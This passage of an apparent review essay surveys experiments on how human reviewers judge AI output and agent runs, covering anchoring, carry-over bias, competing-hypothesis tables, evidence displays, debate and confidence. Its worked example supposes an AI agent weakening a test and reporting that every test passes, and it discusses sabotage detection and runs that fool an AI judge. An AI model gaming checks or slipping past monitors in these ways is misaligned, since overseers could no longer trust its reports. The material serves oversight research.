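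Some people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others faced "forcing", meaning they had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion straight away chose the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time and the right one 8% of the time. With forcing, those figures were 48% and 27%. People with no AI got 49% of these questions right, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions.

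Overall accuracy was about the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). These averages imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and about 72% without it. Forcing reduced people's acceptance of wrong advice much more than their acceptance of right advice, so it made them somewhat more selective. But the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the gains and losses cancelled out. A review team that worries most about an AI judge's mistakes might still want forcing.

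People rated the displays with forcing as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 against 2.64. They also rated these displays slightly lower for trust and for wanting to use them, but those differences could be due to chance. Across all the displays with AI help, though, people resisted wrong advice best with the ones they liked and trusted least. A team that chose its review tool by asking reviewers which they preferred could easily pick one that makes them less likely to resist wrong advice.

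The three versions of forcing did not differ significantly, so there is no sign that a compulsory wait works better than asking for an answer first. Buçinca and colleagues also warn that forcing may mainly help people who enjoy effortful thinking. But when the AI was wrong, accuracy in picking the right ingredient rose by similar amounts for people who enjoy it (from 8% to 29%) and people who don't (from 9% to 26%).

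### Carry-over from one item to the next

The runs a reviewer has just judged can also influence how they judge the next one. Recent studies of this effect mostly test AI judges, which many teams use to decide what people see. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026), models accepted or rejected the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of the proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came right after an acceptance, possibly because a proposal seems better when it follows a bad one.

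Part of that 6.4-point gap would appear even if the judge had no memory. Every batch contained the same 30 proposals, so after a weak one, the remaining 29 are slightly stronger on average. This alone would produce a gap of 3.4 points if the judge always gave each proposal the same rating. The 95% interval for the measured gap is 3.9 to 8.9 points, which is entirely above 3.4, so there is probably some real carry-over, but it may be only half as large as the 6.4-point gap suggests.

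*AMEL* (2026) also needs careful interpretation. Three small models judged 21 items in one conversation, starting with the clear "yes" items and ending with the clear "no" items, and their share of "no" answers rose from 7% to 100%. An unbiased judge's share would rise about as much, because the items were sorted that way. The better evidence of bias is that the models' answers differed significantly when the researchers mixed the two kinds of item together, since order alone should not change any verdict.

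Scores from earlier evaluations can also influence a judge. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* found that information about a prior evaluation shifted the scores of seven of eight models. The effect was weakest for code review.

Some carry-over is sensible. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes an AI that was assessing experts' criticisms of scientific papers. It concluded that one expert had reviewed the wrong paper, then dismissed that expert's remaining comments with almost identical reasoning. The comments do appear to have come from a review of a different paper, so the early conclusion was useful evidence about the later comments. Similarly, if a model has just cheated on a task, its next run on that task deserves more suspicion, but a run by an unrelated model does not. The paper's remedy, to judge each item separately or reset before each one,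 would remove sensible carry-over along with the unwarranted kind.

There is less evidence on people. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) had people correct labels that an AI had already filled in, and found that the AI's early accuracy did not give them a strong, lasting impression of it. This is mildly reassuring about trust in a tool, but it does not show whether one shocking transcript makes the next one look harmless.

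### Inferring bias from clicks

All these experiments find bias by comparing groups, which is no help to a reviewer in the middle of a case. Wall, Blaha and colleagues (2017), in *Warning, Bias May Occur*, proposed six measures that software could calculate while someone works. They rest on two ideas. Coverage is how much of the material a person has touched, and distribution is how evenly they have spread their attention. The software compares both with a baseline in which every click is equally likely to land on any item. For distribution, the comparison is

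χ² = Σ (actual clicks on an item − expected clicks)² / expected clicks

Suppose a run has ten changed tests and a reviewer makes twenty clicks on them, so the expected number is two per test. A reviewer who opens each test twice gets a χ² of 0. One who opens a single test eleven times and the others once each gets 45, although both reviewers have opened every test.

The second reviewer may be fixated on an early suspicion, or may have found the one test that matters. Wall and colleagues warn that none of their measures corresponds to a single bias, and they present the even baseline as a starting point. An even baseline is a poor starting point for transcripts, since most steps deserve little attention. The measures also cover only the data loaded into the tool. If a trace leaves out the step in which an agent disabled a check, a reviewer can have perfect coverage of the trace and never see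 that step.

Wesslen and colleagues used similar measures and found that people trained on the language view used its sorting functions more, while training on the network view had no comparable effect. Researchers can therefore use clicks to detect that training has changed how people search, but not to tell whether the change has made their answers worse.

*Left, Right, and Gender* (2021) tested whether showing people their own pattern of attention changed their behaviour, their decisions and their awareness of possible bias. Its software marked the points on a chart that a user had already explored. The results were inconclusive on whether the marks made decisions less biased, with some mixed evidence that a summary shown after the decision raised awareness. Marking visited steps may still be worthwhile because analysts in the Ariane study lost track of which documents they had opened,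 which was partly why they avoided second searches.

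## Experiments on comparing rival explanations

Marking the steps a reviewer has opened may lead them back to something they missed, but it doesn't prompt them to consider a different explanation. Even the experts in Sieck and colleagues' study seldom compared explanations aloud. Intelligence agencies teach Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), a procedure that requires analysts to compare explanations. The CIA analyst Richards Heuer developed it and described it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999).

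According to the book's chapter on the method, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (ACH), analysts usually pick the answer they suspect, check whether the evidence supports it, and stop looking if it does. Often the same evidence supports other answers equally well. ACH is meant to correct this by having analysts set out all the explanations in one table and test each piece of evidence against every one.

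### Eight steps and one changed test

In the flagged coding run, the agent rewrote the test that the software refuses to start without a password. The first step of ACH is to list the possible explanations, preferably with colleagues who think differently. Here there are at least three:

- Honest repair: the new settings system supplies a password automatically, so the old test no longer made sense.
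- Misread instruction: the agent's instructions were to make most settings optional, and it wrongly took this to include the password.
- Cheating: the agent could not get the old test to pass, so it weakened the test to make the run look successful.

Heuer warns against dropping an explanation just because nothing supports it yet. His example is deception, which leaves little visible evidence if it is planned well. For the same reason, a reviewer should keep cheating by the AI on the list of possible explanations.

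In the second step, the analyst lists the evidence, including their own assumptions and anything missing that should be there if an explanation were true. In the third step, the analyst fills in the table one row at a time, marking whether each item is consistent with each explanation. Heuer also allows a more exact version, where the analyst estimates how probable each item would be if each explanation were true. The table below shows both versions, with invented probabilities.

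| Evidence | Honest repair | Misread instruction | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent called the old test out of date | + (50%) | + (50%) | + (50%) |
| The final report says every test passes | + (95%) | + (95%) | + (95%) |
| The old test fails on the finished code | + (95%) | + (95%) | + (95%) |
| A search of the new system finds no automatic password | − (5%) | + (90%) | + (90%) |
| The agent tried four times to pass the old test before editing it | + (30%) | − (10%) | + (60%) |
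| The final report mentions the changed test | + (80%) | + (80%) | − (20%) |
| Number of inconsistencies | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first three rows fit every explanation, so they can't help the reviewer choose. Heuer compares such evidence to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but gives a doctor little help in identifying the illness. The third row is easy to misjudge. A reviewer who suspected cheating might run the old test on the finished code and take its failure as confirmation. But the old test would also fail after an honest repair, because the software would now start without anyone entering a password.

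In the fourth step, the analyst removes rows like these, keeps a separate record of them, and reconsiders the wording of the explanations. In the fifth, the analyst reads down each column and tries to reject explanations. The explanation with the fewest inconsistencies is probably the most likely, though here all three are tied. In the sixth, the analyst returns to the few items the conclusion depends on and asks what would follow if they were wrong. For example, the reviewer's search might have missed the automatic password. The last two steps are to report how likely every explanation is and to name future events that would show the conclusion was wrong.

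### The same table with likelihood ratios

The three-way tie arises because each minus counts the same. If the items are independent under each explanation, the reviewer can instead multiply the probabilities in each column. The first three rows cancel, and the remaining rows give 0.012 for honest repair, 0.072 for a misread instruction and 0.108 for cheating. The evidence favours misreading over honest repair by 6 to 1, and cheating over misreading by 1.5 to 1. If all three explanations were equally likely at the start, their probabilities would now be 6%, 38% and 56%.

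The three explanations are unlikely to start out equally likely. Suppose that when agents removed a check in the past, 80% of cases were honest repairs, 15% were misreadings and 5% were cheating. The final probabilities are then 37%, 42% and 21%, which makes cheating the least likely explanation, whereas it was the most likely with equal starting probabilities. The reviewer should probably still send the work back, since there is a 63% chance that the agent had no good reason to remove the check, but it would be premature to accuse the agent of cheating.

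The count also depends on where the reviewer draws the line between a plus and a minus. A stricter reviewer might mark the 30% as inconsistent, which would put honest repair last. Heuer admits that the count gives only a rough ranking, because some evidence matters more than other evidence. He tells analysts to decide for themselves instead of automatically accepting that ranking.

### Does the table reduce bias?

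There was little proof that ACH worked when Heuer called it a proven process in his chapter. When Cheikes, Brown and colleagues tested it in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004), they knew of only one earlier experiment, in which ACH had helped analysts with one problem but not another.

Their 24 participants worked for a research company, and half had experience of intelligence analysis. They considered three explanations for the 1989 gun explosion on the battleship USS *Iowa*: a sailor rammed the gunpowder in too hard, friction caused a spark, or the gun captain planted a device. The participants read 60 items of evidence in four rounds and divided 100 points among the explanations after each round. By the researchers' ratings, the evidence in the early rounds favoured the ramming and the device, but the full set favoured friction. Half of the participants rated each item in an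 ACH table as they read it. At the end, both groups gave ramming the most points, 36 with ACH and 43 without.

The more confident people were in an explanation after one round, the more strongly they thought the next round supported it (combined correlation 0.31). They rarely misjudged which explanation the evidence supported; only 14 of 984 ratings had the opposite sign to the researchers' own. But they gave more weight to evidence for the explanation they already favoured. A reviewer who already suspects an agent might similarly recognise an innocent detail as innocent and still give it too little weight.

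ACH did not significantly reduce this tendency overall. Among people without analysis experience, the correlation was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without it. Among experienced people, it was 0.30 with ACH and 0.18 without it. The apparent benefit for novices comes from comparing seven people with five, and the significance test counts each person nine times. The people without ACH also rated the evidence only after reading all of it, so the timing could explain some of the difference. This evidence is too weak to justify giving the table to new reviewers.

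Two later trials also found no reduction in bias. Maegherman, Ask and colleagues, in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, taught 191 law students either ACH or some general facts about bias. Each student then chose 6 of 24 questions to ask about a criminal case. Half of the 24 could incriminate the main suspect, and the other half could clear the suspect. Both groups mostly chose questions that could clear the suspect, so there was little confirmation bias for ACH to remove. Only about a third of those taught ACH used the table. The other trial used material adapted from US intelligence on Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion. ACH had no significant effect on confirmation bias or on the influence of the order of evidence, but the trial had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

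### Does it make people more accurate?

Bias matters mainly because it leads to wrong answers. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) measured wrong answers directly in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*. They randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts, most of them fairly new to the job, either to use ACH after half a day's training or to work however they liked. The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew the size of each tribe, twelve facts about the man, and how common each was in each tribe.

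If the facts are independent, Bayes's rule gives a 46% chance that he was from the Conda tribe, 31% for Dengo, 15% for Bango and 8% for Acanda. Conda was the first choice of 36% of the analysts using ACH and 33% of the others, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Because there were so few analysts, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 24 points worse with ACH to 29 points better. The trial therefore gives no sign of a benefit, but it can't rule one out.

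ACH did change how people worked. Of the 25 analysts who used it, 20 took some account of which facts distinguished between the tribes, compared with 8 of the others. Fifteen checked how far their conclusion depended on their assumptions, compared with 1 of the others. But only 3 used the sizes of the tribes, compared with 13 of the others, and this was a serious omission. Dividing each tribe's final probability by its share of the population shows that the twelve facts fitted Acanda and Conda about equally well. Conda was the better answer because it was six times as large. A reviewer who ignores how rare cheating is would make the same mistake.

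Fourteen of the 25 people in the control group used part of the method without being told to, drawing a table with the tribes across the top and the facts down the side. The trial therefore compares ACH with the habits of people many of whom already do something similar, so it may understate how much ACH would help people who read a transcript and go with their first impression.

Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used a larger sample and vaguer evidence. They asked 227 Canadian graduates whether the suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. Each case had a background check and two informants, with ratings such as "fairly reliable". Participants first stated what probability each rating meant to them, and the researchers used those probabilities to calculate what each person should conclude. Participants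 who used ACH came no closer to those conclusions than participants who didn't.

The six cases were three mirror-image pairs, in which only the roles of gang member and artist were swapped. Answers within a pair should therefore have matched, but they differed by 22 percentage points on average with ACH and 18 without it (p = 0.051). The extra inconsistency with ACH is small, if it is real. Participants were also too cautious, giving answers about 13 points from 50% on average when their own readings of the evidence implied 33.

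### Correcting and pooling the answers

An alternative is to leave people's reasoning alone and correct their answers afterwards. The fifty analysts in the tribe experiment also gave a probability for each tribe. These should have added up to 100%, but their totals averaged 177% with ACH and 154% without it. Karvetski and Mandel describe the ACH group as less coherent, although chance could account for this difference (p = 0.13).

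Software can repair such figures by changing them as little as possible until they add up to 100%. If someone gives 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, it takes 5 points off each. This repair cut the analysts' average error from 23 points to 15, and averaging the repaired figures of all fifty cut it to 9. Averaging the figures of three people was enough to get most of that further gain.

The gains look less impressive compared with two simple answers. Answering 25% for every tribe would have given an average error of 13.5 points, which is better than the typical analyst's even after the repair. Using the tribes' shares of the population would have given an error of 9.5 points, about as good as pooling fifty analysts. However, averaging improved the ranking of the tribes, which it could not have done if the analysts' answers were random, so the answers contained some information.

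A review team could do the same with little effort. If a reviewer puts honest repair at 60%, misreading at 50% and cheating at 40%, software could scale these to 40%, 33% and 27% so that they total 100%, then average them with the figures of two colleagues. The colleagues should answer separately first. Averaging can't remove an error that all three share, such as one caused by reading the same misleading summary.

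### Why it may fail, and what its defenders say

It is hard to defend ACH by saying that people don't follow it when neither trained analysts nor the people who teach it apply it correctly. Only 5 of the 25 analysts in the tribe experiment ranked the tribes by inconsistent evidence alone, as they had been trained to, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides. Dhami and colleagues agree that researchers should test the method as designed, but they also note that the UK Ministry of Defence's own handbook departs from it by having analysts score how likely each item is under each hypothesis and add up the scores.

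Besides, the step they skipped, counting only the evidence against each explanation, may be the worst part of the method because it ignores the information in supporting evidence. Sixty-two Dutch military analysts and cadets compared explanations in an ACH-style table without training in the method. About two-thirds weighed the evidence on both sides, and nearly all of them responded correctly when the credibility of the evidence changed, compared with three of the nine who relied only on contrary evidence.

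Double-counting is harder to fix. Karvetski and Mandel describe an experiment in which ACH users treated two perfectly correlated facts as separate evidence, and did so even more when the overlap was made obvious. In the worked table, suppose the agent's commentary also mentions the changed test, and the final report repeats the commentary. Listing both would give cheating two minuses and rank it last. Likelihood ratios don't prevent this error, since multiplying by the same row twice lowers the probability of cheating from 56% to 24% when all three explanations start out equal. An interface could help by grouping statements from the same source.

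People using ACH also gave weight to useless evidence. Even when they had rated a source as no better than a coin toss, they gave its claims about a third of the weight they gave to claims from completely reliable sources. *Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, argues more broadly that Heuer's approach blames failures on psychological bias and neglects errors of logic. Double-counting is one such error, and people can make it even when they don't favor any explanation.

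Defenders also object that these experiments are unrealistic, because real analysts don't receive a complete list of hypotheses and exact percentages. Dhami and colleagues reply that a method that fails on an easy task is unlikely to succeed on a harder one. This reply is only partly convincing, because ACH is supposed to help people think of explanations they would otherwise miss, and a task that supplies all four tribes can't test that. Such help could be the most valuable part of the method in agent review, where the danger is often that nobody thought of the right explanation.

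The table is also said to record the analyst's reasoning and to help teams discuss their disagreements. It was an unreliable record in the tribe experiment, where 9 of the 25 analysts reached a conclusion that didn't match their own table. On teamwork, *The CACHE study* (Convertino, Billman and colleagues, 2008) found less bias in groups with mixed views. All the groups used a version of ACH, so this suggests that mixing views helps but doesn't show whether the table added anything.

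Even the layout may matter. In another experiment, 161 students and staff at a British university saw twelve items of evidence, already marked as consistent or inconsistent with each of two hypotheses. Some saw Heuer's layout, with a column for each hypothesis, while others saw a row for each hypothesis or a paragraph of text. Most people who saw rows chose the hypothesis that was stronger after accounting for contrary evidence, while most people in the other two groups chose the one with more support. Rows may make it easier to take in all the evidence on one hypothesis before moving to the next, but nobody seems to have tried this layout with transcripts.

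### Evidence without a recommendation

With ACH, the person has to find and mark all the evidence, and a reviewer with five minutes doesn't have time for that. In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed giving that work to software. It would show evidence for and against several options without recommending any, and the person would decide which to examine. A reviewer could select "honest repair" and see, side by side, the agent's remark that the test was out of date and the failed search for an automatic password.

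Benk and Miller's word-puzzle experiment included a design of this kind. Without a recommendation, people took longer and were no more accurate, though they may have avoided the looser criterion seen with recommendations. In each puzzle, people judged only whether a given theme was present, so the experiment could not show whether such software helps people choose between several explanations of the same events.

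Withholding a recommendation doesn't make the display neutral, since the software still determines what counts as evidence for each explanation. If it listed the old test's failure as evidence for cheating, and the reviewer never opened "honest repair", they couldn't tell that the failure fits both explanations. The software should therefore show how each piece of evidence bears on every explanation, including the ones the reviewer hasn't opened.

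## Experiments on what AI help to show a reviewer

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) also tested Miller's idea of showing people evidence without a recommendation, in a larger and more realistic experiment than the word puzzles. At Google DeepMind's request, paid raters checked sentences written by an AI while seeing different amounts of a second AI's fact-check. A review team faces the same two decisions: which items to send to people, and what to show them.

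### Sending people the uncertain cases

The test set held 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence might say that nitrogen and phosphorus help algae grow. Three specially trained fact-checkers had judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority judgment counted as the correct answer.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the majority verdict. They defined its confidence as the share of the remaining outputs that agreed with that verdict, and this measure was fairly well calibrated.

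The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 human raters, whom the researchers recruited online without testing their fact-checking skill, were right 75.1% of the time. Taking a majority vote on each sentence raised that to 80.6%, still below the AI. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using the human majority's verdict on those 280 sentences and the AI's on the rest gave 89.3% accuracy, or about 30 more correct sentences than the AI alone. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which inflates it somewhat, although a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

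Routing of this kind works only if the AI tends to be unsure when it is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested it on knowledge, fact-checking, long-document and deception-detection questions. Routing raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a difference far too small for the study to detect reliably. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing could have added at most 8.9 percentage points.

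The results on deception are more worrying for oversight, because the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones across three sets of deception questions. On one set, SHADE-Arena, which comes from research on spotting sabotage by AI agents, the AI got 58% of the questions right and people got 42%. People picked up warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the AI caught sabotage hidden in routine operations. People could therefore contribute, but the AI's confidence didn't indicate which questions they could help with. If a team sends people only the runs its AI judge is unsure about, no person will review a run that fools the judge into a confident wrong answer.

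### Ten displays for the hardest sentences

The AI was right less often than the human raters on the 280 uncertain sentences. Jain and colleagues split the raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without help, and eight saw different selections from the AI's search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last group saw two complete fact-checks, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. The table shows how often individual raters were right in five of the groups.

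| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |
| Two opposed fact-checks | No clear change | No clear change | 64.9% |

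(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row. The paper also gives 69.3% as the overall accuracy without help, in a chart caption, but only 67.3% fits the breakdown.)

Quoted evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdicts nearly doubled the benefit when the AI was right, but lowered performance by about 16 points when it was wrong, so most of the gain disappeared.

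Raters without help had a d′ of about 0.9, counting agreement with the AI as a hit when the AI was right and as a false alarm when it was wrong. Showing them evidence raised d′ to 1.2, but showing evidence with reasoning and verdicts left it at about 1.0 and mainly made people more willing to agree. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* similarly found that, for advice that combined several kinds of data, richer displays changed how often people followed the advice but not how well they told good advice from bad.

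The benefit of evidence is less certain than the harm from verdicts. The improvement from 67.3% to 73.3% was significant (p = 0.023), but the researchers compared nine displays with no help. Even if none of the nine made any difference, there would be roughly a one in five chance of at least one result that strong. Evidence alone was also not significantly better overall than evidence with reasoning and verdicts. The drop in accuracy when people saw reasoning and verdicts from an AI that was wrong was much less likely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

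Showing raters two opposed fact-checks prevented overreliance, but it didn't help them when the AI's own verdict was right. Raters may have ignored the fact-checks, since this display had twice as much text as the next longest display.

Xu and colleagues tested a middle course, in which people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. On 122 questions where the AI was least confident, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17 percentage points where the AI was right and by 5 where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes this as overreliance on exactly the items where human input matters most, which seems too strong because people with this help did no worse on the AI's mistakes than people without help. The help mostly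 failed to correct errors that people would have made anyway. However, people tended to fixate on the first suggestion, even when the second was right.

Their other display broke each question into smaller ones and asked people only those the AI was unsure about. This helped with some factual questions but not with deception. For a conversation about gardening, the AI produced questions about the advice but none about whether the assistant in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. A tool that divides an agent's run into small checks could fail in the same way. A reviewer might confirm that each file is correct without asking why the agent opened the customer database.

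### What practice did to the benefit

Jain and colleagues then tested the evidence display again with 264 people, collecting enough ratings for a majority vote. Individuals were right on 75.1% of the hard sentences, and the majority vote was right on 84.5%. Combining the majority votes with the AI's verdicts on the easy sentences gave 91.3% accuracy on the whole set, compared with 89.3% when the hard sentences went to people without AI help.

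Practice may account for much of those two points, because the repeat was open to people who had taken part before. A later wave, with about 470 raters per display, also suggests that practice matters. Without help, its raters were right on 74.1% of the hard sentences, up from 67.3%. Evidence gave them no detectable benefit, and routing reached 90.3% without evidence and 90.5% with it. Raters who saw everything, including verdicts and confidence, were right on 70.0% of the hard sentences, which was worse than raters who had no help.

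The practised raters may have learned to find the same web pages themselves. If so, evidence may still help even expert reviewers of agents, who have no time to search the whole transcript. This is a guess, because the raters in this study were crowd workers and reviewed nothing longer than a sentence in its context. Professional reviewers are likely to resemble the practised raters more than the beginners, which is a reason to test a display again after people have used it for a few weeks.

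The study also counts the AI as wrong whenever its final verdict is wrong, but the AI may have found the right quotation and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Showing only the quotation would then remove the mistake. The results don't show what happens when the evidence itself is misleading, because software had checked that every quotation came word for word from a web page, and the web pages were not written to deceive anyone. The nearest equivalent in agent review is a changed line copied from the file. A remark by the agent can also be quoted exactly, but it is only evidence of what the agent wrote.

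### People check when checking is cheap

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested AI explanations on three tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Many researchers had expected explanations to help people catch an AI's mistakes, because a bad argument would reveal a wrong answer.

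In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they would gain from getting it right. If reading the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will do neither and accept the answer. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only when it makes checking much easier.

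In maze experiments, people had to say which of four exits was the real one, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall. On small and medium mazes, the drawn route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions, but on the largest, 50 by 50 squares, it reduced this overreliance. Describing the same route in words ("left, up, right") was no better than giving no explanation, since following the words was about as tedious as solving the maze. When the route changed colour after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.

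In a maze, anyone can see that a path is wrong if it crosses a wall. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let people verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation. Some parts of agent review are easy to verify and others aren't. If an agent writes that it changed a test because the old one was out of date, the reviewer has an explanation but is no closer to checking it. Showing the old and new tests side by side, with the deleted check marked, is more like showing where the path crosses the wall. It may be much harder to show whether the agent had permission to delete the check.

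Links to sources are a simple way to let people check an AI's answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people factual questions that most people get wrong, and gave them answers from a fictional AI called Theta. The table shows how often they agreed with Theta.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
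|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links to sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

Links made people more selective about which answers they relied on, even though people opened a link only about a quarter of the time. Adding an explanation undid most of this benefit when Theta was wrong. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. In one explanation, the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil was followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. An interface could point out such contradictions, for example by placing the claim "all tests pass" next to the last test result in the transcript.

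Some findings fit the cost-benefit account less well. Vasconcelos and colleagues found less overreliance when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. But when Jain and colleagues offered to double raters' hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy, those who saw reasoning and verdicts still relied on them too much. Every display in that study also slowed raters down, quoted evidence more than most, so evidence can't have worked by making the job quicker. A simpler explanation is that raters who saw no verdict had nothing to accept, so they had to form their own view.

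Making checks easy also doesn't ensure that people check well. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once while searching for information with a chatbot, yet overreliance persisted. Some people checked an answer by asking the same chatbot that had given it. A review tool that lets people question an agent about its own run makes the same mistake easy.

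*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), however, found a benefit from combining human and AI review. Reviewers decided whether each of several requirements was met for a default judgment, in which a court rules against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. On most requirements, people with an AI assistant did better than either the assistant or people working alone, and they caught most of its mistakes. They still accepted some wrong recommendations, but gained more from the right ones. One possible reason is that a legal requirement gives the reviewer something more specific to look for than the question "is this run acceptable?"

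### One critic or two debaters

An AI can also help by criticising the work under review. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques, beat individual people, but teams of a human and the AI did not beat the AI alone. A shared critique may also make reviewers agree for the wrong reason. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference paper based on the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers gave it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are weak evidence, but if all the reviewers read one critique that misses the problem, a majority vote won't correct the error.

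Debate is meant to deal with this by having two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested it with 68 people and claims about COVID-19 in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single AI adviser, which argued for a side chosen at random, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

The adviser's small average effect combines a large gain and a large loss. The published breakdown implies that accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the adviser argued for the truth, and fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for a falsehood. These effects largely cancelled out because the adviser was designed to be wrong about half the time. If people reacted the same way to an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time, they would do better with it than with the debate. Debate is therefore most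 attractive when a team has little idea how far it can trust the AI, or suspects that the AI may be arguing dishonestly.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with obscure scientific topics. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a session with one adviser. The rise is less impressive than it looks because each question had two possible answers, so the debate group started below the level of guessing, probably partly by chance, and finished less than eight points above it. With fewer than 100 people in each group, the difference between the groups' final scores is also small enough to be chance. In a separate part of the study, accuracy barely changed when people discussed a debate in small groups, from 63.0% before to 62.2% after.

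Debate may have helped in these studies and not in Jain and colleagues' test because the debaters in that test had only one turn each, the AI had no training in arguing both sides, and the raters could look things up. Carro and colleagues note that in earlier experiments debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, and gave inconsistent results otherwise. Someone reviewing a long transcript is close to the first situation, because they can't read most of it. Two AIs could each cite the steps that support their side, and the reviewer would open those. But none of these experiments used agent transcripts, and a debate won't help the reviewer find a step that both debaters overlook.

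### Confidence on the screen

Displaying an AI's confidence, which is meant to show people when to be careful, does not always protect them from its mistakes. On Jain and colleagues' hard sentences, the AI's confidence was always low, and raters could see this on the screen. Those who saw a verdict with its confidence still did significantly worse than unassisted raters when the AI was wrong. A verdict without a confidence figure had a smaller effect, which fell just short of significance.

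Explaining the uncertainty may not help either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of why the AI was uncertain, explanations of its verdict and no explanation. People in all three groups were about equally confident in their decisions, at 5.7 to 5.8 out of 7. They were more confident when the AI was more certain, but only slightly less confident when it was wrong than when it was right. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions together with an AI. The AI's stated confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer, and the quality of its explanation mattered more.

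Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people answered correctly 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation, while their confidence rose.

The reviewer's own confidence may be a better guide. When Carro and colleagues kept only the judgments people made with at least 85% confidence after a debate, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%, but only a little more than a quarter of the judgments remained. A team could use such ratings to decide which cases need a second reviewer, as long as its display doesn't raise everyone's confidence regardless of accuracy.

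Showing reviewers an AI judge's verdicts also distorts a team's measurements of the judge's accuracy. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labelled texts, and some of these people saw suggestions from a language model. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but made them more confident and pulled their labels towards the model's. When the researchers scored the model against these labels, its F1 score on some categories was up to 0.56 higher than against labels from people who saw no suggestions. A team that wants to know how often its AI judge is right therefore needs some reviewers to label a sample of runs without seeing the judge's verdicts.

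## User studies of displays of an agent's work

Most of the experiments on AI help asked people about a sentence, a picture or a maze, but a reviewer of an agent's run has to judge hours of work. A process display shows the steps the agent took, and an outcome display lists the requirements for the result and marks whether each is met. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried both kinds, and then a mixture, in three studies of twelve people each. All the participants worked at a large technology company and had some experience of AI agents.

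### Small errors in a long list of steps

The first study used Magentic-UI, in which an agent browses the web and runs code while the user can watch, edit the plan or take over. Its interface is mainly a process display, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots.

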